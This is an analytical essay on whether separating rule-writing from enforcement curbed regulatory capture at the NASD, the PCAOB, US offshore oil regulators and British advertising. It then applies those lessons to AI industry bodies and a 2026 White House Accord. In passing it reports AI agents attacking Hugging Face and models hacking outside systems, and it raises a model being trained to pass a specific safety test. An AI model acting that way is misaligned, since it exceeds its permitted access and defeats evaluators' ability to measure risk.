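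Christie and Schultz suspected implicit collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argued instead that the economic characteristics of each stock explained the pattern. SEC staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls on traders' telephone lines, which provided evidence that price data could not. The SEC concluded that dealers who narrowed a spread sometimes faced harassment or refusals to trade. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but dealers can enforce a custom on one another without such an agreement.

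The NASD knew of facts pointing to this custom by 1990. In June 1992 its executives received an internal memo that described the peer pressure and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices, but the NASD did not investigate. It was also slow to punish dealers who refused to trade at the prices they had posted. It acted only on a written complaint, and a dealer who lost the case received a caution or a fairly small fine. Managers asked member firms to rate individual NASD examiners, as if the firms were customers.

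The NASD was much tougher on the dealers' competitors. Some brokerage firms heavily used a system that automatically executed small orders at dealers' posted prices. Dealers complained, and the NASD, which was lax with the dealers themselves, made violations of that system's rules an enforcement priority. Its treatment of these rivals was exclusionary. The SEC also traced several changes in the system's rules to trade associations that the dealers controlled and to an NASD committee on which they predominated. This case comes closer than most to the proof of industry action that Carpenter and Moss demand, although the NASD settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

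In November 1994 the NASD asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to review how it was run. The committee's remit excluded the alleged collusion, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the committee thought that the disciplinary system "works well, albeit not perfectly". But it also thought that the NASD had blurred the difference between regulating brokers and running a market, and recommended a subsidiary for each. The NASD accepted most of the committee's advice before federal investigators had finished. An earlier Los Angeles Times (1995) article reported that the NASD hoped to be seen dealing with its problems before anyone forced it to.

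In 1996 NASD Regulation, a subsidiary of the NASD, took over the policing of brokers, while another subsidiary ran Nasdaq. People from outside the industry made up half of each subsidiary's board and a majority of the parent's. The separation was partial, since the plan in the Federal Register (1996) left the NASD as sole owner of both subsidiaries. It also did not divide policy from implementation, because NASD Regulation and its parent still wrote the rules for brokers and enforced them.

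The settlement's changes to the disciplinary process were less publicised but may have mattered more. Committees of local members could previously block disciplinary cases that NASD staff wanted to bring, and they also judged the cases they allowed. The NASD agreed to end the committees' power to block cases and to have professional hearing officers preside over hearings, though industry representatives would still form a majority of each panel.

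The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff, and agreed to build a record of each order from receipt to execution. The SEC had proposed new rules on how dealers handled customers' orders. It called the reorganisation a significant advance but thought a lasting remedy would also require changes to how the market operated.

### What improved before the NASD split

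Nasdaq spreads fell two years before the NASD was split, so the split could not have caused the fall. On 26 and 27 May 1994, national newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings that dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reported that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly 50 per cent. Apple followed on the next trading day.

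Pressure from the SEC also began to improve enforcement before the NASD was restructured. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought no more than two formal cases a year against larger firms (those that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange) for refusing to honour posted prices. It brought 13 in 1995. Cases over trade reporting rose from three in 1994 to 16 in 1995. The SEC noted that the NASD made these violations priorities after learning of the SEC's concerns.

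The dealers' custom did not disappear once the reforms took effect. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) studied quotes from after the SEC's rule changes and found evidence that Nasdaq dealers were still behaving anticompetitively. Dealers were more likely to use odd price increments on electronic networks that hid their names, which suggests that some still feared retaliation for offering a better price.

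Splitting the organisation also created a new problem. Nasdaq had paid NASD Regulation more than $138 million to regulate its market in 2002 and 2003, but in February 2005 the SEC criticised Nasdaq for failing to pass on suspicious trading that its own staff had noticed. Staff who run a market every day may notice manipulation first, so an independent regulator needs a reliable way to hear from them.

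Nasdaq fully separated from the NASD in 2006, when it began operating as an exchange, and an SEC order (2006) adjusted the NASD's rules to reflect the change. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. As of 2026, FINRA still both writes and enforces rules for brokers, under SEC oversight.

### The two American accounting boards

American accountants lost control of the standards for company accounts in two stages, in 1973 and 2002. Before 1973, a committee of their professional institute wrote the standards. Its members kept their jobs, many of them at accounting firms, and critics thought this made them too ready to accept what clients wanted. In 1973 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the committee, with full-time members who had to give up their outside posts. In 2002 a compulsory fee on public companies replaced voluntary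 contributions and publication sales as FASB's main source of money.

Separation stopped accounting firms from supplying the new board's members, but the firms' clients could still put pressure on the board through Congress. In 1993 FASB proposed requiring companies to count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Technology companies objected strongly, and in 1994 the Senate passed a resolution against the plan. FASB settled for encouraging the change and requiring companies to disclose the cost in a note to their accounts. It made the expense compulsory only in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals.

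The 1973 reform also left audit firms to check each other's work through peer review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly after Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, went bankrupt in December 2001. The following summer, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Congress separated the PCAOB from the auditing profession but gave it the job of both making and implementing policy for auditors. According to the SEC (2026), the board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, carries out inspections and pursues disciplinary cases. FASB still writes accounting standards, but these apply to companies rather than auditors.

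The PCAOB does not depend on fees that audit firms can choose to withhold. In 2026, public companies must provide $280.3 million of its $362.1 million budget, and brokers and dealers must provide another $25.7 million (SEC, 2026). The SEC approves the budget every year.

### What inspections did for audits

By law the PCAOB must inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the SEC, including foreign firms, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies' auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect did better on several signs of quality. For example, they more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported weaknesses in its internal controls.

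The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a long-standing difference in quality. It appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. But governments chose whether to admit inspectors, and those that refused may have differed in other ways that began to matter at about the same time. Lamoreaux describes the result as an association.

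Two other studies point in the same direction. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, made use of inspections reaching American companies at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once inspections had begun, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies, auditors gave adverse opinions on clients' internal controls more often, including for clients whose accounts contained errors. The auditors also charged higher fees.

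All three studies measure the effect of inspection by a public body with legal powers. None compares a regulator that writes its own standards with one that applies somebody else's. They support taking inspection away from the profession, but provide little evidence on whether rule-writers and inspectors should work for different organisations.

### The leak of inspection plans to KPMG

The PCAOB inspects only a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its selection secret for as long as it can. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Another inspector also moved to KPMG, and a third person, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied more lists. KPMG staff used some of the lists to recheck the files of audits that were about to be inspected. The scheme ended in 2017 after a partner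 reported it inside the firm. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty to settle charges over the scheme and cheating on training exams.

A made-up example shows how a leak like this can make the inspectors' published results misleading. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 40 per cent of them are deficient, and inspectors choose 50 to review. If the firm knows which 50 and repairs most of the deficient ones, inspectors may find a deficiency rate of 10 per cent and conclude that the rate has fallen by three-quarters. Across all 1,000 audits, it has fallen only to 38.5 per cent.

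The PCAOB was independent of KPMG in law and funding when this happened. Its weak point was its staff, because the people best able to inspect a large audit firm have usually worked for one and can go back. Separating rule-writers from inspectors would not have helped, since KPMG wanted to know which of its audits would be inspected and did not need to change a standard.

### The accounting boards in 2026

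Both boards still exist, and the PCAOB revised its plans for new standards in October (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). But the SEC has changed the PCAOB's leadership and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at the audit firm EY. He plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). He has also had staff ask for views on which parts of a delayed quality-control standard are unnecessary (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*).

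Critics could see this as drift toward the audit firms. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the budget cut as fiscal discipline and spoke of sparing businesses excessive burdens. A chair's former career does not prove that audit firms caused the changes. The changes show that a public supervisor can weaken an independent body as well as strengthen it, and that separating the body from industry does not protect it from the supervisor.

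National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the main responsibility for punishing auditors may also be moving from the PCAOB to the SEC. In March the SEC advertised posts in a new group that will investigate breaches of auditing standards. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that audit firms "slow roll" them to postpone disclosure. The move would separate sanctions from inspection for a practical reason that has little to do with capture.

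### The offshore oil regulator

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from the energy companies they dealt with, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with company staff. The report mostly concerned employees who managed the oil that companies gave the government in place of cash royalties, not safety inspectors. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026).

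Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to break up the agency a month later, before the main inquiries had reported. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) explains that he thought its missions conflicted. By October 2011 three organisations had replaced it: one for leasing, one for safety and environmental enforcement, and one for revenue. All three still answered to the same secretary, and the safety bureau still wrote the rules it enforced.

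Carrigan doubts that the break-up was based on a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. In *Reform in Real Time*, he shows that officials had been debating a reorganisation well before the spill, but those earlier proposals aimed to collect revenue more reliably by streamlining the agency's work and possibly putting all of it in one government body. The spill changed politicians' views only briefly, and attention had moved back to encouraging exploration before the well was capped.

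In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) challenges commentators who blamed the Deepwater Horizon spill, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident on regulators having several duties. His research partly supports them, because it finds that American regulators with several purposes perform worse on the whole than those with one. But he argues that dividing an agency can make matters worse when its tasks need close coordination. In offshore drilling, for instance, staff who decide which areas to lease and staff who judge whether a well is safe need to understand the same geology.

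There is little evidence that the split made drilling safer. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in strengthening its investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. Even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the split because, according to the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the government also introduced stricter rules on controlling wells and preventing blowouts, required safety management systems and independent verification, and increased inspection capacity.

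On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that ended this arrangement by reuniting leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stays separate. The order's stated reasons are that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies' operations. Those reviews do not settle the matter, because a regulator can fail to notice the company mistakes that cause an explosion. The national commission on the spill had recommended an independent safety agency within the department.

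AP reports that an offshore industry association welcomed the merger because overlapping agencies can cause inconsistencies and delays, while an environmental campaigner called it a "handout to the oil industry". Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The merged agency was operating in November, when *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reported the agency's first sale of a seabed mining lease.

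The offshore split was easy to undo because it depended on orders signed by an Interior secretary, which a later secretary could replace. *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the department had extended the separation as recently as 2023, when it moved safety oversight of offshore wind to the enforcement bureau. The PCAOB's separation from the audit profession is set by statute, so abolishing it would take an act of Congress, although the SEC can cut the PCAOB's budget without one.

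### British advertising

British advertising separates writing the rules from judging whether someone has broken them. The Committee of Advertising Practice, whose members represent advertisers, agencies and media companies, writes the code for print, posters and online advertising. A sister committee writes the code for television and radio. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges complaints through a council, and about two-thirds of the council's members come from outside the industry. The industry therefore has the policy role, which is the reverse of what most supporters of separation propose.

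A small levy on the cost of advertising pays for the whole system. A separate body collects it, so the ASA does not know which companies have paid or how much. This reduces one conflict of interest that affected auditors in Gujarat, because no advertiser can reward or punish the ASA through its fee. The committees and the ASA share staff, however, so the people who investigate complaints work beside those who help draft the codes.

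The advertising industry published its first code in 1961 and set up the ASA a year later, so there was hardly a period when one body both wrote and enforced the rules. Broadcasting is a better comparison, because until 2004 a statutory regulator did both for television advertisements. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then contracted this work out to the ASA and the sister committee. It kept the right to approve changes to the code and to punish broadcasters, so a public authority still backed both the rule-writing and the enforcement. Outside broadcasting, the ASA relies mainly on bad publicity and on media companies refusing to run an advertisement, and it can refer persistent offenders to public enforcers.

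The ASA publishes the number of advertisements it has had changed or removed. This number rises both when advertisers behave worse and when the ASA looks harder for violations, so it is not a reliable measure of whether the system works.

The rules on advertising unhealthy food show the limits of an independent judge. The industry's code for non-broadcast media bars these advertisements where children make up more than a quarter of the audience. A popular website can have millions of child visitors without exceeding that share, and the ASA cannot uphold a complaint about something the code allows. In 2022 Parliament passed a law banning television advertisements for less healthy food before 9 p.m. and paid online advertisements for it at any hour. The ban took effect in January 2026.

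Ofcom has appointed the ASA to apply the ban day to day, so the ASA system is still operating in 2026 and now implements policy made by Parliament as well as by the industry. Making policy and implementing it have proved difficult to keep apart here too. Draft guidance suggested that the ban might cover some advertisements that showed a brand without any particular product. Companies objected, and the government postponed the ban to write an explicit exemption for brands. The dispute went back to the rule-writers, as supporters of separation would want, but they settled it in the advertisers' favour.

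### Where the gains came from

| | US stockbrokers | US accounting | Offshore oil | UK advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | The NASD ignored dealers' price-keeping and pursued their rivals | Accountants' own rule-making, then peer review | Oversight before Deepwater Horizon | No single failure |
| What reformers separated | Regulation from running a market | Both boards from the profession | Leasing, safety and revenue | Code-writing from decisions on complaints |
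| What stayed joined | Rules and enforcement; one parent until 2006 | Auditing standards, inspection and discipline | Safety rules and their enforcement; one secretary | Staff and funding |
| Evidence afterwards | Some anticompetitive quoting continued | Inspection associated with better audits | Limited progress found in 2016 | No clear before-and-after measure |
| Other changes | Publicity, SEC action, $100 million, new trading rules | Statutory powers and compulsory funding | Stricter drilling rules, more inspection capacity | Ofcom's backing for broadcast rules |
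| Position in late 2026 | FINRA continues | Both boards continue; the PCAOB has less money | Leasing and safety reunited in July | ASA continues, with added statutory work |

The best-documented improvements came from publicity and public authority. Newspaper coverage narrowed Nasdaq's spreads within a day, and the SEC's interest was enough to make the NASD enforce its own rules. Before Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, the SEC could generally respond to a failing self-regulatory organisation only by ending its registration or writing rules itself. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator would hesitate to use such drastic penalties.

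In accounting, the improvement came mainly from inspectors with legal powers and compulsory funding. Their separation from the profession probably helped, since Andersen's peer reviewer was another accounting firm that would itself be reviewed by a peer. But Congress changed the inspectors' independence, powers and funding together, and the researchers in Gujarat also changed several things at once, so the studies cannot show how much each change contributed.

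The evidence for separation is strongest where it took a decision away from an interested party. NASD members could no longer block a disciplinary case, and accounting firms could no longer evaluate one another. Neither change required separate organisations to write and apply the rules. No comparable gain is visible in offshore oil regulation, where reformers divided responsibilities differently between government offices but left oil companies' access to officials much as it was.

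The offshore merger may eventually provide better evidence, because it removes a separation while leaving the regulations in force. Researchers could compare inspections, penalties and accidents before and after July 2026. Congress has also ordered 30 new lease sales in the Gulf, which will complicate the comparison because more drilling could bring more accidents. Researchers could adjust for the number of wells, and they could look at the revenue office, which stays separate, to see whether any change extended to the whole department.

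## What AI industry bodies have done so far

AI companies have run joint organisations since 2016, but none has had FINRA's power to punish its members or has inspected them as INPO does. Their history is therefore limited evidence about drift, because these organisations had no enforcement that could weaken over time. That history does include a decade of plans and promises, some of which the companies later changed.

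### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined as a founding member four months later. In their announcement, the companies promised to contribute money and research and to give outsiders as many board seats as they held. The Partnership would publish research and recommend good practice, and it did not intend to lobby governments. Members could ignore its recommendations without penalty.

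Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society groups had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult such groups regularly. It also favoured a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and the Partnership had not endorsed such a ban.

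If Access Now was right that civil society's role was shrinking, the Partnership was drifting. The failure to change companies' attitudes may date from the Partnership's founding, in which case it would not show drift. The letter is also one dissatisfied member's account, and a researcher checking it would need to know which drafts the civil society groups had worked on each year and how often companies' objections prevailed.

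The Partnership carried on, and in 2023 it published guidance for companies that release large general-purpose models. Companies were free to ignore that too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum is a non-profit that its members fund and govern, so civil society groups have no role in it equivalent to their seats on the Partnership's board.

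The founding announcement opened membership to companies that built frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute to the Forum's projects. It included no way to measure this commitment and no consequences for a member whose commitment weakened.

The Forum has published technical reports on testing models and managing their risks. Its founders and several philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, which is small compared with FINRA's yearly budget of $1.3 billion. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum has taken on more work since 2023, which is evidence against drift. But it has no known power to inspect or fine a member, and outsiders cannot judge what members tell each other in confidence.

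### How the Standards Authority lost its supervisor

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI was first planned as a body with federal backing. TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day of its publication in July 2026, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported the same week that the White House was exploring a regulator of its own.

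Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run the regulator under either model the White House was considering by early September. Officials had therefore already settled who would run it, but the companies still expected some federal oversight.

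Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the plan with President Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), which relies on a White House official quoted by Business Insider, reports that Trump made the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan, but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. In that account, Zuckerberg wanted influence over appointments, which could have mattered as much as stopping the order.

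Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination in his 12 September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on one, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month the companies planned to launch it without government oversight.

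The companies approached two former White House officials about running the Authority: Sriram Krishnan, who had advised on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy. ETV Bharat also reports that the Authority would mainly set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies had already made publicly. It could then catch a company that broke its commitments, but it would be a weak check on one that had committed to little.

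Meta still objects to the whole approach. It thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, with no public or private body in charge. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

By 4 December there was no report that the Authority had opened, but its founders had given themselves until early 2027. The plan had lost its supervisor in about ten weeks. This was not drift, because the Authority had no rules or staff that could change. It is also unclear whether the industry caused the change. The three founders had wanted the oversight, though they are now planning to do without it. Meta lobbied over the plan, but Stan reports that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and officials may have opposed it for their own reasons.

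### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. It runs to 308 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The Accord is a voluntary promise and does not set up an organisation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

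1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees repairs.

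The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards. The Accord names no common auditor or test method, so two companies could pass different audits. The findings of each company's auditor go to a committee of its directors, who may be independent of its managers but still have a duty to the company.

The four layers added little to what leading developers were already promising, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple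 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord despite opposing a joint regulator. The Accord instead makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is Meta's position. It has twice as many participants as the planned Authority but no shared tests. The White House helped draft the Accord, which may partly explain this, but companies that disagree will often find it easiest to sign an agreement that requires little of them.

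CNA reported that officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

An auditor hired on the last day of December may therefore start work a month before the company has settled its minimum standards. This gap matters little if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. More importantly, the standards are internal, so each company may choose its own, as under the Illinois law.

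The Accord became more specific in its first two months, so there is no sign of drift yet. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet the deadlines, although a company could hire an auditor on time but give it very little access.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2016 | 2023 | Not open by 4 December 2026 | September 2026 |
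| Companies | Six large technology companies at first, with many later partners | Six | Three founders | Six signatories |
| Outsiders' role | Half the board, under the founding plan | No vote | Not settled publicly | Auditors; officials follow up |
| Penalty for a member | None | None known | Not specified | None in law |
| Change so far | Civil society's role shrank, according to Access Now | More information-sharing | Lost planned federal oversight | Gained dates |

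### Whether companies kept earlier promises

AI companies have an uneven record on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent.

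The 16 companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

Wang and colleagues could score only public information, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. They recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. The scores also come from a single assessment, so they cannot show whether companies were doing better or worse than in 2023.

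Anthropic is a clearer case of a weakened promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

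This is drift in a company's own rule, since the same document required less of Anthropic in 2026 than it had before. The change benefits Anthropic by letting it keep pace with its rivals. It also supports the case for a joint body, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a rule that bound all of them would remove that reason not to pause. Critics can reply that members who abandon a burdensome promise of their own would probably vote to relax a burdensome joint rule.

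Companies keep making new promises. On 4 December Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who helped King Charles develop ten principles for AI, one of which is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Someone would have to decide what that prudence requires before scoring a company on it.

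### Restraint by individual companies

Some companies have been more cautious than their promises required. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within set limits in internal tests. Zuckerberg has said that Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, months after dropping its pledge to pause.

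Several companies have also asked for binding rules. Amodei wants legislation, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulator. This does not fit the theory that companies set up their own bodies to avoid regulation, but they may risk little by asking for a law that seems unlikely to pass. The Trump administration has cancelled an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, and the Los Angeles Times judged in October that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. A company's support for a bill that would restrict it and has a good chance of passing would be stronger evidence against the theory.

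None of these decisions came from an industry body, so a shelved model doesn't show that the Frontier Model Forum works. Likewise, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not evidence that the Forum has drifted. To judge a body, outsiders would need to see how it responds when a member breaks a rule, and no AI body has yet had to make such a decision in public.

Restraint also depends on who is in charge at the company. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is their side of a dispute with their employer, but if it is accurate, the Accord's internal teams will need protection from their managers, which the four layers do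 not obviously provide.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom.

### How AI differs from the older industries

Robinson also said that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. Even at FINRA, a major rule change often takes a few months. If a new generation arrived every eight weeks, two would appear between the signing of the Accord and the January date for minimum standards. An AI body will have to revise its rules much more often than FINRA does, which gives members more chances to relax them and outsiders more revisions to judge.

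The older industries also had clearer things to measure. Stockbrokers' regulators can compare the price a customer paid with the prices on offer at that moment, and nuclear inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns. AI evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure the most important dangers. Suppose one auditor gives Halden 5 a risk score of 23, and a year later another auditor, using a different test, gives its successor a 15. The lower score could mean that the new model is safer or that the second test is easier. Running the first test on the new model would help to show which, provided that Halden had not trained the model to pass it.

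Secrecy is more familiar, since INPO also keeps its reports from the public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a check in the nuclear industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no comparable power, and according to ETV Bharat, people in the industry told reporters that it lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. Some secrecy in AI is justified because a report explaining how a model helped make a poison could be dangerous, but a body could still publish its verdicts and any changes to its tests.

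### Whether few members make policing or collusion easier

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, writing in the Washington Examiner, supports an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, but an AI body might begin with three, and Hoefer thinks such a small membership increases the danger of capture. He would not let members decide which companies the rules cover, and he would end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, so the body would have to prove that it had not become a cartel.

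There are good reasons to expect a small group to police itself better than a large one. Suppose an accident would cost the industry $30 billion in lost business. If three developers shared the loss equally, each would lose $10 billion and would have a strong reason to watch the other two. If 3,200 firms shared it equally, each would lose about $9.4 million, and most would leave the watching to someone else. Three companies can also monitor one another easily, and journalists can monitor all three.

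However, punishing a member is harder in a small group. FINRA loses about 0.03 per cent of its membership when it expels an ordinary broker. If three members contribute equally to a body's budget, expelling one would lose the body a third of its income and any influence over that company's models. Because leaving would do the same damage, a member could also threaten to leave, and the others might relax a rule to keep it.

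Economists' standard model of cartels shows why having few members can help both policing and collusion. Suppose an agreement is worth $600 million a year, split equally among n members. A member that breaks it takes the whole $600 million for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody gains anything more. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, keeping the agreement for good is worth $600 million divided by n(1 − δ) to each member. This is at least $600 million when δ is at least 1 − 1/n, a threshold that is lower when there are fewer members.

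| Members | Yearly share for each | Least that next year's dollar must be worth today for members to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $200 million | 67 cents |
| 6 | $100 million | 83 cents |
| 3,200 | $187,500 | 99.97 cents |

Three members will keep the agreement if they care moderately about the future, but 3,200 would have to care about the future almost as much as the present. The calculation is the same whatever they have agreed to do. If they agreed to run an expensive safety test, a member could cheat by skipping it and releasing its model early. If they agreed not to run the test, a member could cheat by running it and advertising a safer product.

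The two agreements may not be equally stable in AI. If releasing a model early wins a lasting lead, breaking the strict agreement could be worth, say, three years of the industry's gains instead of one. Three members would then keep the agreement only if they valued a dollar next year at 89 cents or more today. Breaking the lax agreement pays less, unless many customers would switch to a developer because it tests more thoroughly. If few would switch, a small group could find it easier to stay lax together than to stay strict. A government could reverse this by punishing early releases, as could large customers by insisting on the test.

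The model also assumes that members quickly notice when one of them cheats. They would notice an early release, but they might not notice that a rival had run a test badly. The evaluators who are due to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help expose bad testing if they were free to tell the other members what they found.

Past cases do not settle the matter either. INPO, the best-known example of companies successfully policing each other, had only 26 member utilities in 2010. But Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads wide even though they far outnumbered frontier AI developers, so a large membership does not prevent collusion. The utilities' lack of competition and their strong regulator probably mattered more to INPO's success than their number.

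Antitrust law also has difficulty distinguishing good agreements from bad ones. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing "to reduce the quality of their products" and to improve them more slowly. That description could fit both an agreement to delay a dangerous model and an agreement to save money. Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to coordinate on slowing down. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's promise of regular meetings might serve as one, although a court may not accept a one-page voluntary pact as an exemption from a statute. A waiver could require the companies to publish what they agreed at each meeting and why, which would help outsiders distinguish safety rules from cartel rules.
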